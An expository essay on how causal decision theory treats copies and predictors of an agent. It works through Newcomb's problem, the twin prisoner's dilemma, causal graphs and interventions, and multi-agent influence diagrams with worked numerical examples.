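# How causal decision theory handles copies and predictors of the agent that uses it

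## Causal decision theory and two problems about agents that resemble or predict each other

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a person who faces a very good predictor of her choice. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), gives the opposite answer to that puzzle. Under EDT, one should choose the action with the highest expected utility when the choice itself is treated as evidence about the outcome. The two theories lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions, but they can lead to different choices when someone else thinks very much as the agent does or has predicted what the agent will do. In those cases, it is also hard to say what a causal decision theorist should imagine when she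 weighs her options.

### Two rules for choosing

A decision theory specifies which option is rational for an agent, given her beliefs and preferences. It represents her beliefs as probabilities and her preferences as utilities, which are numbers for how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In both CDT and EDT, the rational option is the one that maximises expected utility, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it.

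The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* both use the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He might reason that he will either pass or fail, that in both cases he would have had more fun without studying, and that he should therefore not study. This is a dominance argument, in which one option dominates another if it turns out better whatever the state of the world. The argument fails here because studying changes the odds of passing. In the textbook's version, the student assigns a utility of 1 to passing after studying, −8 to failing after studying, 5 to passing without studying and −2 to failing without studying. He is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying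 has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so he should study.

Both theories endorse that calculation, though they read the 90% differently. In EDT it is the probability of a pass *given that* he studies, or how confident an observer would be of a pass on learning that he had studied. In CDT it is the probability that he *would* pass if he were to study. For an action A and possible states of the world S:

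- EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)
- CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(if the agent did A, S would hold) × U(A and S)

The numbers are the same for the student because studying is a sign of passing only to the extent that it helps him pass. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads should become more confident that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

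Evidential and causal decision theorists also disagree about when a dominance argument is sound. Everyone agrees that the states must be in some sense independent of the actions, since the student's argument failed because his states (pass, fail) were not. Evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, which means that learning which action the agent takes must not change the probability of the states. Causal decision theorists require only that the action not causally influence the states.

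### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which this difference is worth a million dollars. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the problem at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles were dominance and the maximisation of expected utility, and he was troubled that they conflicted when both looked compulsory.

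Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the problem in this form in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has made her prediction and gone. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

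Let dollars stand for utility, and suppose the agent believes the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice she makes. An evidential decision theorist calculates that one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take only box B. A causal decision theorist reasons that the agent's choice cannot change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing has an expected utility of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so the agent should take both boxes.

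The causal calculation originated in a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker suggested reconciling Nozick's two principles by replacing ordinary conditional probabilities with the probabilities of statements like "if I did this, that would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion and published it in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news, which EDT maximises, from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants, which CDT maximises. Other versions of CDT followed, and writers who work with causal diagrams express the same idea as an intervention on the agent's action. These versions agree on Newcomb's problem, but after more than fifty years philosophers have reached no consensus on whether to take one box or two.

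### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without a twin

The other problem comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one year. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confessing "defecting".

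If the second prisoner defects, the first serves five years by defecting and eight by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her *best reply*, the action that gives her the best outcome given what the other player does. If the second prisoner cooperates, the first serves no time by defecting and one year by cooperating, so defecting is again her best reply. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it is better for her whatever the other prisoner does.

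A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which is a best reply to the others. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here, since either prisoner could save a year by defecting. The outcome in which only one of them defects is not an equilibrium either, since the cooperator could cut a sentence of eight years to five by also defecting. The dilemma is that mutual defection is the only equilibrium, yet both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation.

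Dominance and best reply are easy to confuse because they support the same action in this game, but in some other games they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) compares this game with the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever her partner does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter's best reply is to hunt whatever her partner hunts, so neither action dominates and there are two equilibria. A hunter therefore has to form some view of what her partner will do.

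In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The players did not keep to the equilibrium, but Nash replied that this did not make it irrational to defect in a single round. In a long series, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The problems about copies and predictors are usually about a single round, where neither player can do that.

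In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. Each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they choose in separate rooms without communicating, and neither choice affects the other.

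An evidential decision theorist cooperates because, given that she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. A causal decision theorist defects, by the same algebra as before. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. When both twins reason this way, each gets $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether this result counts against causal decision theory.

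### Lewis's comparison

Here are the agent's own payoffs in the two problems, Newcomb's on the left and the twin dilemma on the right.

| Newcomb's problem | Box B is full | Box B is empty | Twin dilemma | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

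The two tables have the same number in every cell. In both problems, the agent picks the row and something outside her causal influence fixes the column, yet her choice is strong evidence about the column. Lewis (1979) therefore argued, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

Lewis's argument removes the inessential details of the two problems step by step. Both problems offer the agent a thousand dollars, to take or leave. In both she may also receive a million, and nothing she does now affects whether she will. The problems differ only in the condition for the million. In Newcomb's problem she gets it if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand, and in the dilemma she gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his. But Lewis pointed out that the prediction need not come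 before the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to believe the prediction or even make one, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament and watching what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

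An obvious worry is that real prisoners are poor replicas of each other. Lewis replied that they hardly need to be good ones. Let a be the agent's confidence that the process predicts correctly if she takes the thousand, and b her confidence that it predicts correctly if she leaves it. By the evidential calculation, leaving the thousand is worth $1,000,000 × b, and taking it is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − a). Leaving it comes out ahead exactly when a + b is greater than 1.001, that is, when the average of the two is above 0.5005. A replica barely better than a coin toss is enough to set the two theories at odds. (The prison-term version needs a closer resemblance, since the stakes there are less lopsided, but an agent who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does already has an evidential reason to stay silent.)

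Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in both problems, however reliable the process and however alike the prisoners. If his comparison works, anyone who answers the two problems differently has to explain why, but it does not show who is right. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, have argued that the two puzzles do differ in significant ways. One obvious difference is that the twin has payoffs of her own and is trying to do well, whereas the predictor has no stated payoffs. So one can ask whether a pair of choices in the twin dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, but the question has no clear sense in Newcomb's problem until someone specifies what the predictor wants.

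### Decisions about a world that contains the decider

A decision is self-referential when the agent's model of the world contains something that depends on how the agent decides. The agent in front of the boxes faces such a decision. Her best evidence about whether box B is full is what sort of chooser she is, so she needs to forecast her own choice, but that choice depends on the reasoning she is still doing. A farmer deciding whether to bring in the hay doesn't have this problem, because the weather he needs to forecast doesn't depend on how farmers decide.

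With the payoffs above, a causal decision theorist can avoid the difficulty because p and q happen to drop out of the comparison. They don't drop out in a stag hunt against a twin, where the best action depends on what the twin will do, and the twin is working through the same question at the same time.

One way to make the notions of a psychological twin and a brain-reading predictor exact is to suppose that the agent is a computer program. Lewis allowed that a replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer". A program's source code determines what the program does with each input. Anyone who has the code can copy the agent by running it on a second machine, or predict what the agent will do by studying the code or running it ahead of time. If the program uses no randomness, copies that receive the same inputs must give the same output. Copies that receive different inputs may act differently,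 for instance if one is told that it is the first player and the other that it is the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a rival to both CDT and EDT, compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. When the agent is a program, weighing an action that its code does not select means supposing that a fixed computation has a different result, which is rather like supposing a different sum for 6288 + 1048. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* treats reasoning from such logically impossible suppositions as necessary for a decision theory that suits generally intelligent agents embedded in their environments.

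A defender of causal decision theory has to answer three questions about agents that resemble or predict each other. How should the theory represent an agent's decision when others can inspect the causes that produce it? What does it recommend when the agent's opponent runs the same source code? And in Newcomb's problem, does holding the contents of box B fixed wrongly ignore the predictor who filled it?

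## How the theory represents the agent's own decision

If a predictor can read an agent's source code, then the agent's choice has causes, and an accurate causal model has to include them. Causal decision theorists who use diagrams do include these causes, but leave them out when they calculate an action's value. Leaving them out doesn't imply that choices are uncaused, although some philosophers think the theory needs a claim of that kind.

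### Deleting one factor

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows stand for direct causal influence, with no loops. The nodes that have arrows into a variable are its parents. Each variable comes with a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, one multiplies together the matching entry from each table:

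- P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value and removes every arrow that leads into it. The notation for this, do(A = a), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the formula, the factor for A disappears and every other factor stays as it was:

- P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(A = a)) = the same product without P(a | parents of A), for states in which A = a, and zero for all other states

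A graph for which this recipe correctly gives the effects of interventions is a *causal Bayesian network*. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use such networks to compare decision theories. With E for expected value and U for utility, the two theories value an action as follows:

- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), observations]
- EDT: E[U | A = a, observations]

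Both theories let the agent use whatever she has observed before choosing. Conditioning on A = a keeps only the states in which A = a and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The factor P(a | parents of A) stays in the product, so conditioning gives more weight to states in which action a was likely given its causes. Intervening deletes that factor, so the causes of the action keep the probabilities they had before the intervention.

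MacDermott and colleagues explain that one can estimate the evidential quantity by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they chose and how they fared. Estimating the causal quantity would mean assigning the agents actions at random. Whoever assigns the actions must be outside the system, so that even a Newcomb-style predictor could not have foreseen the assignment.

### The palm reader

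In Minding Our Way's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares imagines a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. He asks whether a person who wants a happy life should have surgery on her palm.

In the simplest version, her destiny is good or bad with equal probability. The fortune is always good if she has the surgery, and otherwise it matches her destiny. She receives $100 if her destiny is good and $10 if it is bad. The surgery costs $10 and changes her palm, but it changes nothing else that matters to her.

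To evaluate the surgery, a causal decision theorist replaces the Surgery node with a constant "yes". The payoff is then $90 with a good destiny and $0 with a bad one, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × $0 = $45. With a constant "no", it is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $10 = $55, so she should keep her palm as it is.

Soares contrasts this with someone who notices that nine out of ten people with good fortunes do well, and who books the surgery for that reason. An evidential decision theorist need not make this mistake. She conditions on having the surgery, and if she knows that surgery always produces a good fortune, she learns nothing about her destiny from a fortune obtained that way. No arrow leads into Surgery yet, so conditioning on it gives the same $45 and $55 as intervening on it.

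For the theories to disagree, the choice has to carry news about destiny. Suppose, as an addition to Soares's story, that whatever makes for a happy life also inclines people towards palm surgery. Draw an arrow from Destiny to Surgery, and let 80% of people with a good destiny have the operation, against 20% of people with a bad one. Half of all people then have it, and it follows that P(good | surgery) = 0.8 and P(good | none) = 0.2. The possible states look like this:

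| Destiny | Surgery | Payoff | Probability before intervening | Under do(Surgery = yes) | Under do(Surgery = no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | $90 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Yes | $0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | No | $100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | No | $10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on surgery keeps the top two rows and rescales their probabilities from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, so EDT values surgery at 0.8 × $90 + 0.2 × $0 = $72. Conditioning on no surgery gives 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28, so EDT now favours surgery by $44. CDT still values surgery at $45 and no surgery at $55, because intervening deletes the factor P(surgery | destiny), the source of the new correlation.

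An evidential decision theorist can question whether a reflective agent would ever face the first pair of numbers. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a hidden cause of someone's choice has to work through her beliefs and desires, which she can usually notice. Suppose destiny influences the choice only through a feeling of confidence. Once the agent has noticed whether she feels confident, her choice gives her no further evidence about her destiny. If g is now her probability of a good destiny, the surgery is worth $90 × g and no surgery is worth $90 × g + $10, on either theory. Eells's defence works when the agent can detect the cause by introspection. It is less clear that it works for a program that can't inspect its own code and faces an opponent that can read it.

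### Two ways for a decision node to have nothing before it

The causal decision theorist evaluates the action in a graph where do(Surgery = yes) has left the Surgery node with no parents. Her original graph still has the arrow from Destiny to Surgery, and she still uses it to represent how people come to have the operation. Newcomb's problem works the same way. The agent's disposition influences both her choice and the prediction, and she can use everything she knows about her disposition to estimate p, the probability that box B is full. She then deletes the factor for her choice and leaves p unchanged, so the causal calculation uses the same p for one-boxing and two-boxing.

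An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with decision and utility nodes that assigns no probabilities to the decision node. Arrows into that node show what the agent observes before she chooses. MacDermott and colleagues borrow the drawing conventions of influence diagrams (squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities) but warn that their models are not influence diagrams, because they assume a probability distribution over the decision.

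The 0.8 in the amended palm example has no place in an influence diagram. It depends on how probable surgery is given each destiny, and that is exactly the table an influence diagram leaves blank. One could fill in the blank with any rule that responds only to what the agent observes and gives every option some chance. Conditioning and intervening would then agree once she has made her observations, so the diagram leaves nothing for evidential and causal decision theorists to disagree about. A causal Bayesian network can represent an unobserved cause of the choice, such as source code that someone else has read, and the causal decision theorist then disregards that cause for the length of one calculation. (Diagrams with several decision makers leave all of their decision nodes blank.)

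The deletion also helps with actions that the agent is sure she won't take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if a deterministic agent is not going to do something, an accurate description of the world gives that action a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Intervention avoids this problem because the calculation never uses the probability of the action. Someone with no chance of having the surgery can still work out that it would be worth $45.

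Adding a little randomness to the agent's behaviour does not fully fix the problem with conditioning. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The agent would therefore count the damage against the action in its evidential calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein also object that intervention requires a single node for the action. A computer's action is the joint behaviour of a great many transistors, and it isn't obvious which of them the node should include. Suppose some of the computations that lead to an action would overheat the machine. One could add a node for heat as an effect of the action, but two computations might end in the same action and produce different amounts of heat, so the action alone doesn't determine how hot the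 machine gets. Soares and Fallenstein say that some graph could probably capture such problems, but they don't think it is clear how.

Nor does the mathematics identify the agent's node for her. The textbook chapter *Intervention* has a chain in which studying causes a pass and a pass causes a prize. One can apply the do-operator to any of the three variables, including the prize, but the student controls only whether he studies. So the theory needs to be told, from outside the formula, what the agent controls. (Some proposals have her intervene on the rule behind her action, and they can reach different verdicts.)

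### Is a choice an intervention?

The agent can do this arithmetic even if she is certain that her genes and upbringing fix everything she does. She can also get the same numbers without deleting any arrows. Lewis's version of causal decision theory has her divide her credence among *dependency hypotheses*, which are detailed propositions about how the things she cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. The palm example has two, one in which her destiny is good and one in which it is bad. In both, surgery would only cost her $10. She finds the value of surgery under each hypothesis, $90 and $0, and weights both by 0.5, her credence in each hypothesis before she takes her own choice as evidence. The result is again $45 for surgery and $55 for no surgery.

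Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), gave interventions a much larger role. They proposed that causal and evidential decision theorists use the same rule, conditional expected utility, but disagree about which event to condition on. An evidential decision theorist conditions on the action, while a causal decision theorist conditions on a separate event, an intervention, that brings the action about. An intervention in this technical sense is a cause of the action that the graph leaves out, that affects other variables only through the action, and that is independent of the action's other causes.

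Suppose people who take a supplement are healthier, but only because health-conscious people both exercise and take supplements. In a clinical trial, participants take the supplement because the researchers pay them to. The payment doesn't depend on how much they care about their health, so a participant's taking the supplement is no longer evidence that she exercises. If an agent's decision is like the payment in this respect, then conditioning on it gives the causal answer without any special causal rule. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the formal claim that one can treat probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock have endorsed applying the idea to decision theory.

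On this view, whether the agent should take one box or two depends on whether her decision is an independent cause of her action, and she can be wrong about that. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that an agent who thinks she is intervening is sometimes wrong. If a predictor is right in every possible case, not just in every case so far, the action cannot differ from the prediction. It could differ if her decision were an independent cause of the action, so she is not intervening. Stern concludes that she should condition on her action and take only box B. He says the same of a predictor who is right 95% of the time, provided the errors are due to irreducible chance and not to an omitted cause. One-boxing is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth $51,000.

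Pearl thinks agents should always represent themselves as intervening when they make a decision. Several philosophers have added that someone who faces a perfect predictor has no real decision to make, because what she will do is already settled. Stern borrows a reply from Michael Dummett, who wrote that the thought of the predictor already knowing "may fill me with despair: but it will not help me to decide". The agent doesn't know which box she will take, but she knows that she will do whatever she decides. Stern thinks that is enough for a decision, and I don't see how determinism would change that.

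An agent will often be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern imagines a hundred people facing a predictor who is right 95% of the time. Ten of them have libertarian free will without knowing it, and all of the predictor's errors are about those ten. Each person should therefore be 10% confident that her decision is an intervention. An obvious rule is to average the causal and evidential values of each option, weighting the causal value by the agent's confidence that she is intervening. With the payoffs above, this rule favours two-boxing only if she is more than 899/900 sure that she is intervening.

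Stern rejects the averaged rule because a choice can depend on some of an action's usual causes and not on others. Moriah wants to dye her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, while an obsession with Halloween leads to both yellowish skin and being ostracised at school. Her intention to use the dye may well come from such an obsession, but not from iron deficiency. The averaged rule would let fatigue count against the dye. Under Stern's final rule, she considers what her *intention* is evidence for given each causal hypothesis, so only ostracism can count against it.

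Stern acknowledges that his rule has a drawback. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, but smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Nearly everyone in the literature, including many evidential decision theorists, thinks that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. Stern's rule can advise her not to if the gene may be shaping her intentions. He suggests that people overlook this possibility because they think of their decisions as interventions by default. That may be right, but it is a guess about psychology, and it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to abandon the view that she should smoke.

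Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, agrees that interventions may be unavailable but draws a different conclusion. An agent's disposition might fully determine what he does, and a predictor might be fallible only because her evidence about him is poor. His action then has no independent cause, but he still has a choice. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, though almost nobody thinks they have libertarian freedom. A defender of interventions can reply that the cause only has to be independent of the variables in the graph, as Moriah's intention is when the graph covers only iron, skin and fatigue. But in the problems about copies and predictors, the graph has to include the disposition behind the choice.

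Schwarz also points out that an independent cause need not be the agent's doing. If random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box, they count as interventions in the technical sense, but it would be absurd for her to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that such a fluctuation occurs. Stern can answer this objection because he requires the independent cause to be the intention that results from her deliberation.

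A further difficulty, which Schwarz credits to Stern, arises even when a suitable intervention exists. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, the intervention and some good outcome each have a chance of 0.9. On the second, each has a chance of 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses. But intervening is evidence for the first hypothesis, and conditioning on it raises her credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. Her probability for the good outcome therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she intervened because of that increase, she would be acting on a correlation with no causal influence behind it, so conditioning on an intervention does not give a causal decision theory here.

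As a remedy, Stern goes back to Lewis's method and weights each causal hypothesis by the agent's prior credence in it. Schwarz accepts the remedy but argues that it makes interventions redundant. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of box B are no longer a matter of chance, so "the box is full" and "the box is empty" belong to different hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether one conditions on the action or intervenes on it.

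In the amended palm example, whether the theory favors surgery depends on how the hypotheses are divided. If a single hypothesis covers both good and bad destiny, and destiny works by shaping the agent's intentions, then under Stern's final rule surgery is worth $72 and no surgery $28. If the two destinies are separate hypotheses, the values are $45 and $55. Schwarz's way of dividing them looks better for a causal decision theorist, because her choice can't affect her destiny. It also lets her apply her theory to an agent whose code determines its output. But she then has to defend the theory as a view about which probabilities should guide a choice, since she can no longer appeal to a special fact about how choices arise.

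### Can an agent predict her own act?

There may be a principled reason to leave the decision node blank. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they were right, the 50% chance of surgery in the palm example could be an observer's estimate, but not the agent's own while she is deciding. This would not directly refute EDT, because EDT needs the probability of a good destiny *given* surgery, and one can take such conditional probabilities as basic.

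One reason for the thesis is that a prediction seems to leave the agent nothing to deliberate about. If a smoker knows there is a 45% chance that she will decide to smoke tonight, it is unclear what she still has to decide. Stern offers two responses. The smoker can leave her decision out of the model, so that the 45% is the chance that she smokes if she makes no decision and acts from habit. He admits that this looks unprincipled, since her decision is part of the world too. Or she can use a set of possible chances without committing to any of them. A simpler answer is that only certainty would settle the question, since a person can be fairly confident that she will give in to a habit and still be wondering whether to.

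Another argument concerns betting, the traditional way of measuring confidence. Suppose the agent in the palm example is offered a free bet that pays $20 if she has the surgery. By the causal calculation, having the surgery is now worth $65 and not having it is worth $55, so she has it. Her willingness to bet on the surgery shows that the bet gave her a reason to have it, and tells us little about how likely she thought the surgery was beforehand. Critics of the thesis, including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, don't accept that she therefore had no such probability. Even if offering the bet changes the probability it is meant to measure, she could still have had one before the offer.

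The critics seem to be right about the psychology, since people do predict choices they haven't yet made. A weaker thesis is still tenable, that an agent shouldn't count the probability of an act for or against it, and the causal formula is consistent with this because it omits the factor for that probability. Her self-prediction can still affect the calculation through her beliefs about everything that shares a cause with her choice. In the amended palm example, an agent who becomes sure she will refuse surgery should lower her probability of a good destiny to 0.2. The causal values then fall to $18 for surgery and $28 for no surgery. If she becomes sure she will have it, they rise to $72 and $82. Refusing is worth $10 more in both cases, so here the prediction makes no difference to what she should do.

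What the agent expects to do herself matters in a stag hunt against a twin. If a shared stag is worth 4, hunting stag alone is worth 0, and hunting hares is always worth 3, she should hunt stag only if she is more than 75% confident that her twin will. Her best evidence about his choice is what she expects to do herself. She still needs a probability for his decision even if she assigns none to her own decision node.

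## How influence diagrams represent games

An influence diagram of the stag hunt gives no probabilities for either hunter's decision, and neither hunter can calculate an expected utility without probabilities for what the other will do. Game theorists supply them by looking for an equilibrium. This method assumes that each player could change how she chooses while the other's way of choosing stayed the same, which is doubtful when the other player is a copy or a predictor of her.

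### Drawing a game

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams from one decision maker to several. A journal version with the same title followed (Koller and Milch, 2003). Each decision node and each utility node belongs to one player, and a utility node gives its player's payoff for every combination of its parents' values. The remaining nodes are chance nodes, which represent things that no player chooses and which have ordinary probability tables. An arrow into a decision node still shows what the player observes before she chooses. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, draw these arrows as dotted lines to distinguish them from arrows that show dependence.

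In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each lay down a coin. Alice wins $1 from Bob if the coins show the same face and loses $1 to him if they differ. When the players move simultaneously, neither decision node has any parents, and arrows run from both decisions to both utility nodes. "Simultaneously" here only means that neither player knows the other's move, so the diagram would be the same if Bob laid down his coin an hour later in another room.

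If Bob sees Alice's coin before choosing, the diagram has one more arrow, from her decision to his. A *decision rule* assigns a probability to each option for every combination of things the player might observe. Without the arrow, Bob's rule is a single number, his probability of showing heads. With the arrow, he has one probability of showing heads if Alice shows heads and another if she shows tails, so he can win every time by showing the opposite face.

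### Finding a best reply

A decision rule has the same form as the table of a chance node, so if Alice puts a rule into Bob's decision node, that node becomes a chance node and hers is the only decision left. She can then set her node to each option in turn and calculate her expected utility, as a lone causal decision theorist would. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, note that these diagrams in effect model decisions as interventions, although Koller and Milch did not require the arrows between other variables to be causal. Hammond and colleagues add that requirement and call the result a causal game.

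In the simultaneous version of matching pennies, let q be the probability that Bob shows heads. Intervening on Alice's node does not change q. Showing heads is worth q × $1 − (1 − q) × $1, or 2q − 1 dollars, and showing tails is worth 1 − 2q dollars. Alice should show heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below.

An evidential decision theorist who accepted the diagram would get the same numbers, because the diagram shows no common cause of the two choices. If she thinks that Bob reasons as she does, she will object that the diagram leaves something out.

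Bob solves the same diagram, but he fills Alice's node with a rule and leaves his own blank. Each player is therefore uncertain about the node the other leaves blank. The number q is Alice's forecast of what Bob will do, and Bob doesn't use it in his own decision.

Replacing a choice's usual causes with an intervention can discard useful information. *Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) describes two prisoners whose instincts are affected by things they can't measure, such as the temper of the police or the competence of their lawyers. In the ordinary game-theoretic analysis, each prisoner overrides instinct, and in equilibrium both betray each other and get −1.9. The same payoff table for deliberate actions fits two different cases. Both prisoners get 0 by following their instincts if those instincts suit the circumstances well. If they suit them badly, following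 them gives each prisoner about −2.4, while doing the opposite gives each 0.

An influence diagram can represent this if a prisoner notices her instinct before she acts. The diagram then has a chance node for the instinct, with an arrow into her decision, and she chooses a rule for responding to the instinct. Like Eells's defence of evidential decision theory, this approach doesn't help a player whose opponent knows something about her that she can't observe.

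### How equilibrium ends the regress

Alice's best reply depends on her forecast of Bob, whose choice depends on his forecast of her. Suppose she expects him to show heads and so plans to show heads. If Bob foresees this, he will show tails. If she foresees that, she will show tails too, and he will then show heads. This brings them back to where they started, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

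Nash's solution is to let equilibrium strategies include probabilities. If Alice shows heads with probability p, heads is worth 1 − 2p dollars to Bob and tails is worth 2p − 1.

In equilibrium, q cannot be more than one half. If it were, Alice's only best reply would be to show heads for certain, so p would be 1. Bob's only best reply to that is tails, which would make q equal to 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning with the faces swapped rules out any q below one half, so q must be exactly one half. The probability p must also be one half, because otherwise Bob would strictly prefer one face and q would be 0 or 1. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to show heads half the time. Each then wins nothing on average, and neither can do better by changing only their own rule.

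The equilibrium is a pair of forecasts that would still be correct if both players knew them. It gives Alice no reason to prefer tossing her coin to always showing heads, since both earn her $0 on average when Bob shows heads half the time. But if she always showed heads and Bob knew it, he would always show tails. The calculation finds the equilibrium forecasts but doesn't explain how the players come to have them.

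An equilibrium of this kind exists in any of these diagrams in which every player has perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she has done or observed. (Hammond and colleagues give a weaker condition that is also enough.) A game may have several such equilibria. The stag hunt has two in definite choices and a third in which each hunter goes after the stag with probability 0.75. In such a game, a player who knows only that her partner is rational doesn't know what to expect.

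### When a player needs the other's rule

Koller and Milch distinguish games in which a player needs to forecast another player's decision rule from games in which she doesn't. Alice's decision *strategically relies* on Bob's if changing only Bob's decision rule can make an optimal rule of hers no longer optimal. Bob's decision is then *strategically relevant* to hers. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same definition for a related class of models.

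In simultaneous matching pennies, each player's decision relies on the other's. If Bob sees Alice's coin first, his decision no longer relies on hers, because he should show the opposite face whatever her strategy is. Her decision still relies on his, because she should show heads if he always shows heads regardless of her coin, and tails if he always shows tails.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same diagram as simultaneous matching pennies, but neither prisoner's decision relies on the other's, because defecting is the best reply to any rule the other might follow. Koller and Milch provide a test for reliance that uses only the diagram's arrows. To test whether Alice's decision relies on Bob's, one adds a parent to Bob's decision node to represent his rule, then checks whether information could flow from that parent to Alice's payoff, given what she observes and does. The test detects every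 case of reliance, but a positive result shows only that Alice's decision would rely on Bob's for some set of probabilities and payoffs on the same arrows.

A player who has seen another player's move may still need to know the rule behind it. In Koller and Milch's card game, Alice looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and Bob sees her bet but not the card. Bob needs to know Alice's rule to work out how likely the card is to be high when she bets. If high and low cards are equally likely and Alice always bets on a high card but never on a low one, a bet means that the card is high. If she also bets on a third of the low cards, the probability of a high card given a bet is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75, and if she bets on every card, it is 0.5.

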